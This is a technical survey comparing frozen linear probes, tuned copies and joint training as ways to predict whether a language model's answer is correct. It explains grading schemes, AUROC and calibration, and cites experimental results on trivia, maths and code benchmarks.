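# Frozen probes and joint training for predicting whether a language model's own answer is correct

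## What a correctness predictor is and the ways to train one

A correctness predictor is a component added to a language model to estimate the probability that the model's answer is right. The model itself gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, but not for the correctness of the finished answer. The predictor's main use is gating, in which a system acts on answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The threshold is higher when a wrong answer would do more harm.

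A language model is a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Hidden states carry some information about whether the model's answer is right, and a small added network, the correctness head, can turn them into a probability that it is. The model without the head is called the backbone. Researchers disagree about whether to change the backbone while training the head. Some freeze its weights. Others let the head's training signal update the backbone too, which changes the hidden states, because states learned for predicting the next token may not be the best ones for judging answers. Papers on both sides use the same terms for different set-ups, so the terms need to be defined first.

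### Grading the answers

Training a head requires examples labeled 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Each label comes from asking the model a question with a known answer and comparing its answer with that reference. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, write this as z = 1 when a ≡ a\*, where z is the label, a is the model's answer and a\* is the reference. The difficulty is in deciding whether the two answers are equivalent.

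Comparing an answer with the reference is trivial for multiple-choice questions, and for programming tasks pass or fail can serve as the label, as in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026). Free text is harder. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, work mostly with SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. They accept an answer if it contains the reference as an unbroken run of tokens and is not too much longer than the reference, since a model could otherwise pass by copying the whole passage. If an answer fails this test, they still accept it if its token overlap with the reference is at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

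Plain string matching can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, as Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. It rejects "NYC" when the reference is "New York City", and it accepts a rambling answer that contains the right phrase among several wrong ones. They instead show the question, the reference and the answer to a second language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and have it reply yes or no to whether the answer is correct.

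None of these schemes needs a human to grade each answer, so labels are cheap. But the head learns to predict the grader's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. In SQuAD, each training question has one reference answer, while validation questions often have several. The same answer can therefore count as wrong in training and right in testing, and a head trained on the stricter grades will give scores that are too low. Labels also apply to a particular model's answers, not to the questions, so if the model is trained further, the old labels may describe mistakes it no longer makes.

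### From hidden state to probability

The simplest correctness head is logistic regression on a single hidden state h:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid σ then maps w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1. In the backbone that Alves and Vermeersch use, h has 2,304 entries, so the head has 2,305 adjustable numbers, compared with about two billion in the backbone.

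Training usually minimises the binary cross-entropy, which for a label y is

L_correct = −[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

A wrong answer (y = 0) that gets a score of 0.6 costs 0.92. The same answer with a score of 0.9 costs 2.30, so confident errors weigh heavily. Differentiating this loss gives two gradients:

∂L_correct/∂w = (p − y)·h

∂L_correct/∂h = (p − y)·w

The gradient for w adjusts the head. The gradient for h gives the direction in which the hidden state would have to move to improve the prediction, and adjusting the head cannot move it. The dispute is over whether to discard this second gradient, as with a frozen probe, or propagate it back through the layers to change the weights that produced h, as in joint training.

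Heads vary considerably from this basic design. Kapoor and colleagues use a small feed-forward network instead of a single linear map. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) describes a head with about five million parameters that takes attention patterns as well as hidden states as input. Xu and colleagues keep the linear map but clip its output to the range from 0 to 1 and minimise the squared error (p − y)². Kapoor and colleagues also train a variant without a separate head. They pose correctness as a question with two possible reply tokens, one for yes and one for no, and use the model's probability for "yes" as the score.

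### Before the answer or after it

A head takes as input the hidden state at one token position, and two choices of position are most common. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use the hidden state after the model has processed the question and before it has generated anything. Alves and Vermeersch use the one at the last token of question plus answer. In models of this type, the hidden state at each position can depend only on the text up to that position, so only the last one can reflect the passage, the question and the whole answer in a single vector. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) calls the two tasks "answerless" and "answerful" prediction.

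Before the answer exists, a head can only estimate how often the model succeeds on questions like this one. If the model samples its answers with some randomness, even a perfect predictor could do no better than predict the success rate. A head that sees the answer can in principle detect an error in it. For 17 × 24, which is 408, a head without the answer might give 0.9 because the model usually gets such products right. A head that sees a reply of 418 could score it lower, whatever the model's usual record. The advantage of scoring before the answer is that the question can go to a stronger model or a person without first generating a doubtful answer.

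Whether a head learns to predict if a particular answer is correct or how well the model does on the question depends on the training label as well as the token position. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives its head hidden states from both before and after generation, but the training target for each answer is the average reward of *other* answers to the same question. The head therefore estimates how well the model does on the question, rather than whether that particular answer is correct.

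### Ranking and calibration

Two measures recur throughout this literature. AUROC (some papers write AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. ECE, the expected calibration error, concerns the scores as probabilities: of the answers that score about 0.7, are about 70% correct? To compute it, sort the answers into bins by score, commonly ten bins of width 0.1. In each bin take the gap between the average score and the actual share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

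ECE = Σ (n_m/n)·|acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, acc_m is the share of answers in bin m that are correct, and conf_m is the average score in bin m.

A head can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE. Here are six invented answers:

| Answer | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.99 |
| B | correct | 0.98 |
| C | correct | 0.96 |
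| D | wrong | 0.94 |
| E | wrong | 0.92 |
| F | wrong | 0.91 |

In all nine pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one, the correct answer scores higher, so AUROC is 1. All six scores fall in the top bin. Their average is 0.95 and half the answers are correct, so ECE is 0.45, which is very poor. Anyone who treated the scores as probabilities and acted on every answer scoring above 0.9 would act on all three wrong answers.

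Now suppose a head gives 0.5 to all six. Its ECE is 0, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared gap between score and label, depends on both calibration and ranking. Lower is better, yet the head that ranks perfectly gets 0.43 and this one gets 0.25. A low ECE or Brier score on its own is therefore weak evidence that a head can separate right answers from wrong ones.

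Poor ranking is usually the worse fault, because calibration is easy to repair afterwards. Platt scaling, one common repair, fits two numbers on a batch of graded answers and uses them to stretch and shift the scores. In the example, a rescaling that pushed scores above 0.95 towards 1 and the rest towards 0 would bring ECE close to zero. But a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores does not change AUROC, so if D had scored above A, it could not correct their order.

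### Four arrangements

The four ways to train a predictor require two more tools. The first is a LoRA adapter, which changes a backbone by adding relatively few parameters. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the rank that Kapoor and colleagues use, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Removing BA restores the original layer exactly, so the adapter can be turned on and off.

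A stop-gradient, sg(h), passes h forward unchanged but counts as a constant when training computes gradients. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses one in a setting unrelated to correctness. Its added head takes a "detached" copy of the hidden states as input, so a loss on that head sends no gradient into the backbone.

| Arrangement | Which weights change | Which model answers | Whose errors the head predicts |
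|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | The head only | The original model | The original model's |
| Tuned copy | The head, plus a copy of the backbone or a switchable adapter | The original model, with any adapter off | The original model's |
| Joint training | The head and the shared backbone; both objectives change the backbone | The jointly trained model | The jointly trained model's, if the labels keep up with it |
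| Companion predictor | The head and the backbone; only the answering objective changes the backbone | The backbone that is learning | The current backbone's, if the labels keep up with it |

One formula covers all four. Write θ for the backbone's weights and φ for the head's. Joint training minimises

L(θ, φ) = L_task(θ) + γ·L_correct(h(θ), φ)

L_task is the loss that trains the model to answer, such as next-token prediction on good answers or reinforcement learning that rewards correct ones. The weight γ sets how much predicting correctness counts relative to L_task. *BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a loss of this form for diffusion language models with a head that flags wrong tokens. Diffusion language models fill in masked text several tokens at a time. Training with a loss of this form updates the backbone using ∇L_task + γ·∇L_correct, and the two terms can conflict.

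The stop-gradient goes on h, between the backbone and the head:

L(θ, φ) = L_task(θ) + γ·L_correct(sg(h(θ)), φ)

The head still receives its own gradient, but the backbone now receives only ∇L_task, and γ affects only how fast the head learns. This is the companion predictor. If θ is held fixed, L_task drops out, leaving a frozen probe. A tuned copy is a duplicate θ′ of the backbone trained only on L_correct, while the original θ produces the answers.

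The head of Alves and Vermeersch is a frozen probe. Xu and colleagues build a tuned copy as a second full-sized model with a linear head on its last hidden state. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) makes its tuned copy with adapters trained only to predict the original model's accuracy. The network cannot answer questions at all with those adapters on, so they have to be off when it answers. A tuned copy requires a second pass through a large network after each answer. Kapoor and colleagues, whose adapter method also uses two sets of weights, say they would prefer a single model that did both jobs without switching. The prospect of such a model is the main attraction of joint training.

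Choi and colleagues train a companion predictor, a linear head that they refit on a buffer of recent answers at every step of reinforcement learning while the backbone learns. The algorithm uses the head's prediction as a baseline, subtracting it from the reward before updating the backbone. The head therefore affects the backbone's training through this baseline, although no gradient passes between them through the hidden states.

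*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses joint training in the strict sense, adding a probing loss with a weight of 0.02 to ordinary fine-tuning, though its head compares numbers and does not judge the model's answers. Liu and colleagues describe two earlier systems closer to this task, RemeDi, which trains all the weights, and PRISM, which trains adapters. For a system with adapters, like PRISM, "we used LoRA" does not identify the arrangement, because the set-up is a tuned copy if the adapter is removed before the model answers, but joint training with fewer trained parameters if the adapter stays on and alters the weights that produce the answers.

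"End-to-end" is the most confusing term because it applies to both tuned copies and joint training. In both, gradients from the correctness loss run through the backbone. A tuned copy can lose its ability to answer questions without consequence, since it isn't used to answer them, but joint training can damage the deployed model's answers. Evidence that end-to-end training produces a better predictor in a tuned copy therefore doesn't show that sharing weights is safe, and harm from sharing weights isn't a reason to avoid a tuned copy.

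Other terms also vary in meaning between papers. Xu and colleagues, who compare "joint" with alternating training, use "joint" to mean that two separate networks learn at the same time. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses "frozen probe" for a probe fitted once on a base model and then applied unchanged as that model trains. From here on, these terms have the meanings given in the table.

### What can get worse

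Training a correctness predictor can make the model's answers worse, but only if it changes the weights that produce them. Frozen probes and tuned copies leave those weights unchanged, so they avoid this risk. With a companion predictor, the backbone may still deteriorate, but the head's gradient cannot be the cause. Comparing the model's accuracy on the same questions before and after training, preferably including tasks outside the training set, shows whether its answers got worse.

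Any way of training the predictor can also leave it less accurate than another would have, with a lower AUROC or a higher ECE on held-out questions. This is hard to measure under joint training because the model's answers change along with the head. Suppose a model makes 40 errors in 100 answers, 30 obvious and 10 subtle, and joint training eliminates the obvious ones. AUROC may well fall because only the subtle errors remain, even though the head is no worse at detecting any given error and the model is much better. AUROCs computed on different models' answers are therefore not directly comparable. A fair comparison either uses the same set of answers or reports task accuracy alongside AUROC.

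A predictor also needs to match the deployed model. A head can do very well on its test answers even though the deployed model no longer gives those answers. If a developer fits a frozen probe in March and fine-tunes the backbone in June, the probe's labels come from the older model. Its input has changed too, because the June backbone computes different hidden states for the same text. A full tuned copy is less affected because it computes its own hidden states, which the June update doesn't change, but it also learned from the March model's mistakes. In both cases, the developer can check the predictor by collecting fresh answers from the current model, grading them, and recomputing AUROC and ECE.

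## The case for leaving the model frozen

Supporters of frozen probes argue that a model's hidden states already contain the information needed to predict whether its answer is correct. Whatever makes the model likely to get a question wrong, such as a poorly learned fact or an unfamiliar kind of problem, also affects the states it computes while answering. If a small head can detect this signal, changing billions of weights to make it clearer adds risk and computation for little gain.

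Freezing the model also keeps its answers the same, so any tests the developer ran before adding the head remain valid. The head learns from the mistakes of the same model that people will use, at least until the developer updates that model. Joint training can change the model, so the developer has to test whether these advantages remain. A separate copy of the model tuned to predict correctness has both advantages but takes more compute to run, because a frozen probe reuses states from a pass the model makes anyway.

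Freezing the model's weights also makes training faster and cheaper. The hidden states for a given text never change, so a researcher can compute them once, store them and fit any number of heads to them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fit a probe to 10,000 stored states in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Training Gnosis, the five-million-parameter head in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, for a 20-billion-parameter backbone cost about $25, including generating the answers it learned from.

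### Fitting a linear probe

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* describes the procedure clearly for a four-billion-parameter model and 444 programming tasks. The first step is to choose which token's hidden state to probe. The study uses the last token of the prompt, whose hidden state has 2,560 entries. The best token is less obvious with chat models, because a template adds several marker tokens after the question. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) try each marker token and keep the one that works best.

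The layer is the second choice. The programming study considers the last eight of the model's 36 layers, and Lugoloobi and colleagues search all of them. For each candidate layer, the next step is to standardise the hidden states, so that entries with large values do not dominate the fit. Each entry h_j becomes

h̃_j = (h_j − m_j)/s_j

where m_j and s_j are that entry's mean and standard deviation over the training examples. The programming study then applies principal component analysis, which replaces the 2,560 entries with a smaller set of combinations that keeps 95% of their variance.

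The probe itself is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, called L2 regularisation. It minimises

average of L_correct + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training set has about 355 tasks. A head with 2,560 weights and no penalty could usually fit that many examples perfectly even if the labels were random, so a good fit to the training data would mean nothing.

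The probe has to be tested on held-out tasks that played no part in choosing the token, the layer or λ. Some settings score well by chance, so choosing the best one on the test set would overstate the probe's performance. The programming study sets aside 20% of the tasks and chooses the settings by five-fold cross-validation on the rest. It then refits the probe with the chosen settings and scores it once on the tasks it set aside. Over 50 random splits, the mean AUROC was 0.881. Layer 30 was chosen 16 times and layer 29 was chosen 13 times, but the layers differed very little. Lugoloobi and colleagues add a final step, Platt scaling on validation data.

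An even simpler probe needs no optimisation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues average the hidden states that preceded correct answers, average those that preceded wrong ones, and use the difference between the averages as w. About 160 questions were enough for a robust probe, and a probe built from 2,560 performed as well as one built from the full set of 48,540.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why so little data is enough. Across 11 models, a subspace of two to eight dimensions captures the signal best. Within it, classifying a state by whether it is closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones comes within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe. Extra dimensions mostly add noise. For GPT-2, AUROC falls from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. However, the researchers supplied the correct and incorrect answers, so the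 result concerns how a model represents answers it reads, which may differ from how it represents its own mistakes.

### What a probe can tell from the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested question-only probes on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted each probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and then applied it unchanged to other datasets. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the same labels but gave it only a general-purpose text embedding of the question, a vector from a separate model that summarises the question's meaning. These are the ranges of AUROC across the six models:

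| Test questions | Frozen probe | Text-embedding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The probe outperformed the text classifier on most of the factual datasets it wasn't trained on, which is good evidence that it picks up information about the model as well as the question. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, and the probe gave these low scores, below those for questions the model tried and got wrong. The 70-billion-parameter model had the best scores on TriviaQA and the medals questions. But on arithmetic, asking that model to state its confidence as a percentage worked better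 than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.84.

These probes failed on word problems, but they had been trained only on trivia. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained theirs directly on maths and code. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the competition problems of the MATH dataset and 0.77 on GSM8K. For two small coding models, the AUROC was about 0.9, where success meant that at least one of five programs passed.

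Scores like these are good enough to help choose which model configuration should answer a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a probe for each of five configurations and sent each MATH problem to the configuration with the best balance of predicted success and cost. This matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive configuration at about 70% lower cost.

### What the answer adds

In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate classifier at each token position in written-out maths solutions. Classifiers towards the end of the solution predicted correctness better, although even those at the first few tokens beat chance. The choice of layer mattered little. Their final verifier, LiLaVe, takes hidden states from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens, scores each of these 80 states with boosted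 decision trees, and averages the scores. It was trained on only 1,000 questions per dataset.

Gnosis takes in much more: the final layer's hidden states for the whole text, and the attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. It compresses both to a fixed size, so the head's compute does not grow with the length of the answer. Two small encoders summarise the compressed inputs, and a final network turns the two summaries into a probability. Gnosis was trained on the backbone's own graded answers to about 14,000 maths problems, with two attempts at each, and 40,000 trivia questions.

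On competition maths, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.95 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 0.86 for a small network that read only the final answer token. On trivia the scores were 0.87 and 0.71, and on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions outside the training data, they were 0.80 and 0.69. ECE roughly halved in all three cases. For the same Qwen3 model, Gnosis also outperformed a separate eight-billion-parameter reward model, and took 25 milliseconds per answer where the reward model took one to two and a half seconds. For GPT-OSS-20B's maths answers, however, Gnosis scored 0.85, below the 0.92 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

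A Gnosis head trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model also predicted whether a four-billion-parameter sibling's maths answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a head trained on the sibling itself. Most of what the head learned therefore seems to be common to the model family, which complicates the claim that it reads a model's knowledge of its own errors. Transfer works less well between models that write in different styles, such as one that reasons at length and one that answers directly.

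*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) compares hidden states, token probabilities, attention, and the size and effect of each layer's update to the hidden state as predictors of correctness, mainly in a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. Hidden states are the best single source by a wide margin. Adding the other signals raises AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.839 on questions like those in training. The gain is larger on Natural Questions, a dataset the head was not trained on, where AUROC rises from 0.795 to 0.814.

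They also retrained the head with some tokens blanked out. Removing the answer tokens hurt performance most, but when the model answered from memory, the AUROC fell only from 0.839 to 0.831 on familiar question types and from 0.874 to 0.842 on TriviaQA. Most of what the head uses for such questions is therefore available without the answer tokens. This makes sense for factual recall, where the main issue is whether the model knows the fact, but there is less reason to expect it for a long calculation that can go wrong halfway.

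*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probe designs under matched conditions, because earlier methods differed in features, training data and tests all at once. Raw hidden states and attention features were hard to beat on data like the training data, while structured and compressed features held up better when the data changed. The prompt and the labeling method also significantly affected the results, so one probe's apparent advantage over another may come from how researchers prompted the model or graded its answers.

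### What surface controls rule out

A probe could score well without detecting anything about the model's abilities. For example, longer programming tasks may be harder, and the hidden state could encode the prompt's length. In the programming study, prompt length alone predicts success with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove this effect, the study uses a linear fit to predict each of the hidden state's 2,560 entries from prompt length, then subtracts the prediction. A probe fitted to what remains still reaches 0.842, down from 0.881, so length explains only a small part of the result. The subtraction removes only linear effects, but more flexible models given only the length did no better than 0.657.

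A probe might also use vocabulary as a shortcut. Lugoloobi and colleagues test this with TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. For single maths answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe scores 0.84, word counts 0.64 and question length 0.61. But question length scores higher than the probe for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.73 to 0.68), and word counts score higher on code for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (0.83 to 0.81). Researchers therefore need to run these controls for each model and task.

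Unlike either control, the text embeddings used by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues capture the meaning of a question, and on TriviaQA they beat the probe for five of the six models. Liu, Tang and Tung set a harder test by fine-tuning a text encoder of 110 million parameters on the question and the model's answer, without access to hidden states. When the model answered from memory, this encoder scored 0.831 on familiar question types, nearly matching the 0.839 of the head that read internal signals. On TriviaQA, which neither had trained on, the encoder scored 0.765 and the head 0.874. When the model also had a passage to read, the gap on Natural Questions was far larger, with the encoder at 0.620 and the head at 0.896.

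A high AUROC on familiar questions is weak evidence that hidden states hold information the text lacks, because a classifier that sees only the text can do nearly as well. Hidden states have an advantage mainly on unfamiliar questions. If a developer's users keep asking the same kinds of question, a text classifier might be enough, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

A probe might also measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than for this model in particular. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this on problems from the AMC, an American school maths competition, using difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes recovered these human ratings more accurately than they recovered the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64. But for GPT-OSS-20B, probes fitted to the model's results predicted its failures better than the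 human ratings did. Hidden states thus contain information about both general difficulty and something specific to the model.

### Transfer between datasets

The main weakness of a simple probe is that a direction fitted on one dataset may not work on another. Probes fitted on trivia, for example, scored near chance on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted probes on GSM8K itself and got AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.77 across seven model configurations. Hidden states therefore do carry a signal for maths, but the trivia probes used the wrong direction to detect it.

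Cho and colleagues found a more extreme case. Probes fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of correct and hallucinated answers, which is worse than guessing. Probes fitted on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, and their directions were almost at right angles to those of the TruthfulQA probes. Averaged over three other datasets, the TruthfulQA probes scored only 0.39 to 0.66. Fitting on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models of at least a billion parameters, and all but one of these scored about 0.79 or higher. The older GPT-2 models hardly improved. The gains came from training the probes on more varied data while the language model stayed frozen.

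A probe's threshold may not transfer to a new setting even when its ranking does. For Ministral 8B, the probe fitted on trivia ranked the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.84. But with a threshold also chosen on trivia, it classified only 50% of them correctly, compared with 77% for a probe and threshold fitted on city questions. A system that uses a probe for gating would need some graded answers from the new setting to reset the threshold.

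### Reasoning models and weak linear probes

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons before answering. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted question-only probes to predict whether a majority vote over five of its answers would be right. Averaged over three maths datasets, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy rose. A small nonlinear network reached 0.76 at the high setting. They take this as a sign that more reasoning preserves the signal but makes it harder for a linear probe to separate.

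The results for each dataset at the high setting give that reading little support:

| Dataset | Test questions | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The linear probe scores higher on the two large datasets, and the nonlinear probe's whole advantage comes from AIME, an advanced school competition. The model answered 28 of the 30 AIME questions correctly, which leaves 56 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The linear probe's AUROC of 0.375 means it ordered 21 of those pairs correctly. The difference between 0.64 and 0.76 therefore depends on where each probe happened to rank two wrong answers. A linear probe fitted on MATH scored 0.679 on the same 30 questions.

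Firmer evidence shows that prediction gets harder in some cases. On 2,975 AMC problems, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 at the low reasoning setting to 0.691 at the high one, but it did not fall on MATH. A likely reason for the decline is that the probe reads a state computed at the end of the question, which cannot reflect mistakes the model may make or correct thousands of tokens later. Training the backbone would not remove this limit, but reading the finished answer might. Gnosis does this with the backbone still frozen, and it reached an AUROC of 0.96 on competition maths for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons at length.

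A poor linear probe shows only that one weighted sum of one hidden state does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a hidden state had two entries, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the model was right whenever their signs matched. No linear probe could do better than an AUROC of 0.5, because neither entry alone predicts correctness. The product of the two entries would predict it perfectly, but a linear probe cannot compute that product.

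A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong token or layer, or because it was trained on too few mistakes. Too few mistakes is a serious problem with strong models. If GPT-OSS-20B got 96% of the 598 AIME training problems right, as its reported accuracy on the older papers suggests, the probe had only about two dozen failures to learn from. Larger heads, more tokens and harder training questions can address these faults without training the backbone, although a larger head needs more data and can pick up more accidental patterns. Beating a linear probe on the final token therefore does not show that the backbone needs training. A fairer comparison is with a head like Gnosis that has access to the whole answer and the same graded examples.

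## The case for training through the model

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights only to predict the next token. The hidden states therefore keep information that helps with prediction, which often doesn't include whether an answer is correct. After a finished answer, the next token is likely to be a line break whether the answer was right or wrong, so pretraining does little to make the state at that position distinguish the two cases. Supporters of training through the model argue that a head on a frozen model can use only what the state already contains, while joint training can make the layers below compute what the head needs.

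Joint training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to h, (p − y)·w, which a frozen probe discards. Propagating this gradient back through the layers can change which earlier tokens the last position draws on and what the layers do with them. The layers could learn, for example, to compare the answer in the text with the one the model would give now, and to pass on the result. A frozen probe can use such a comparison only if the model already learned to make it during pretraining. How much tuning helps therefore depends on how much the frozen states leave out, which has to be determined by experiment.

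### Predicting "I know"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an early predictor of this kind. The predictor was a head that estimated P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone.

To make the labels, they had the model write 30 answers to each question, sampling tokens according to its own probabilities, and graded every answer. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 30 times, with 20 labels of 1 and 10 of 0. The loss on that question is then

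−[20·log p + 10·log(1 − p)]

which is lowest at p = 20/30. The head therefore learns the model's success rate on the question, even though each label is only 0 or 1. Such labels are noisy, and Kadavath and colleagues found that they needed unusually large batches, of 7,680 examples, to learn from them.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trained the entire model along with the head, in sizes from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The paper's reason is that a new head starts out untrained, so the model can't predict P(IK) without fine-tuning. That is a good reason to train the head, but it doesn't explain why the weights underneath should change too. The labels came from the original model's answers, so the trained predictor is a tuned copy of the model whose answers it predicts. The paper shows that such a copy can predict well, but it reports no frozen version for comparison,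 so a frozen probe might have done just as well.

They trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter predictor on trivia alone and another on four kinds of task. Neither version trained on GSM8K. These are the AUROCs:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
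| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Transfer from trivia ranged from excellent on arithmetic to poor on LAMBADA and GSM8K. Calibration suffered more. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained predictor gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would give. Training every weight in a very large model did not remove the transfer problem that frozen probes have. More varied training questions helped in both cases.

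Other results are harder to explain as mere recognition of difficult topics. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the predictor put the chance of a correct answer at 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the predictor's training questions had included no such articles. On maths problems, correct hints raised the predicted chance more than incorrect ones did, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

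### Frozen and tuned predictors compared

Kapoor and colleagues ran the comparison that was missing, with three predictors:

- **Probe**: a small feed-forward network that reads the last layer's hidden state, with the backbone frozen.
- **LoRA**: the same network, with adapters added to the backbone and trained along with it.
- **LoRA + Prompt**: adapters again, but with the yes-or-no question in place of the separate head.

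The experiments used six models: the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. The training set had about 20,000 graded examples from 16 collections of questions on science, common sense, reading and other subjects. Temperature scaling, which rescales all the scores with a single number, used 2,000 held-out examples. Training for both LoRA versions also penalized moving away from the original model's predictions. A training run took between one and three GPU-days, whereas a simple probe on stored states can take minutes.

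The main test was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Kapoor and colleagues used the standard multiple-choice format and an open-ended format, for which they removed the answer options so the model had to write its own answer.

On multiple choice, the frozen probe beat the methods that need no training, such as asking the model for its confidence. On open-ended questions it fell clearly behind LoRA + Prompt. The paper shows this comparison only in a chart, but it reports an average AUROC of 0.716 and ECE of 0.108 across the six models for tuning with the penalty. A predictor with that AUROC is useful but still ranks a wrong answer above a right one more than a quarter of the time.

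Tuning on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to beat the untrained methods, and it worked almost as well as tuning on 20,000. Results kept improving with more examples, but the gains shrank after about 5,000. Even if labels are expensive, the number required isn't a strong argument against tuning, although some frozen probes need only a few hundred.

The strongest evidence for tuning comes from a change of question format. Kapoor and colleagues trained predictors on either multiple-choice or open-ended questions and tested them on the other format. Transfer from multiple choice to open-ended questions was harder, and the frozen probe did not transfer well. LoRA + Prompt did. Even when trained only on multiple choice, it did better on open-ended questions than a frozen probe trained on them. A better fit to the training format can't explain this result, because only the frozen probe was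 trained on the format being tested.

They also tested LoRA + Prompt on 62 easy programming problems, although its training data contained no code. Here the comparison was with asking the untuned model directly whether its program was correct:

| Model | Correct programs | AUROC, asked directly | AUROC, tuned | ECE, asked directly | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 of 62 | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
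| Mistral 7B | 17 of 62 | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 of 62 | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 |

Ranking improved by about 0.2 for all three models, but calibration improved for only one. The LLaMA-2 figure could easily have been different, since it depends on where the predictor ranked just two correct programs. The table also doesn't include a frozen probe, so it supports training on graded answers but doesn't show whether the backbone has to change.

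### What the tuned model uses

A predictor could score well by learning which questions the model tends to get wrong, without judging the answers. To test how well this works, Kapoor and colleagues kept the correctness labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect ones. Even examples labeled correct now contained wrong answers, so only the question could reliably predict the label.

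LoRA + Prompt trained on this data did about as well as the frozen probe trained on the real answers, but much worse than LoRA + Prompt trained on the real answers. Recognising difficult questions therefore accounts for much of a predictor's performance, while the further gain from tuning depends on connecting the question with the answer given. This fits the argument that tuning teaches the layers to make a comparison that next-token prediction did not require.

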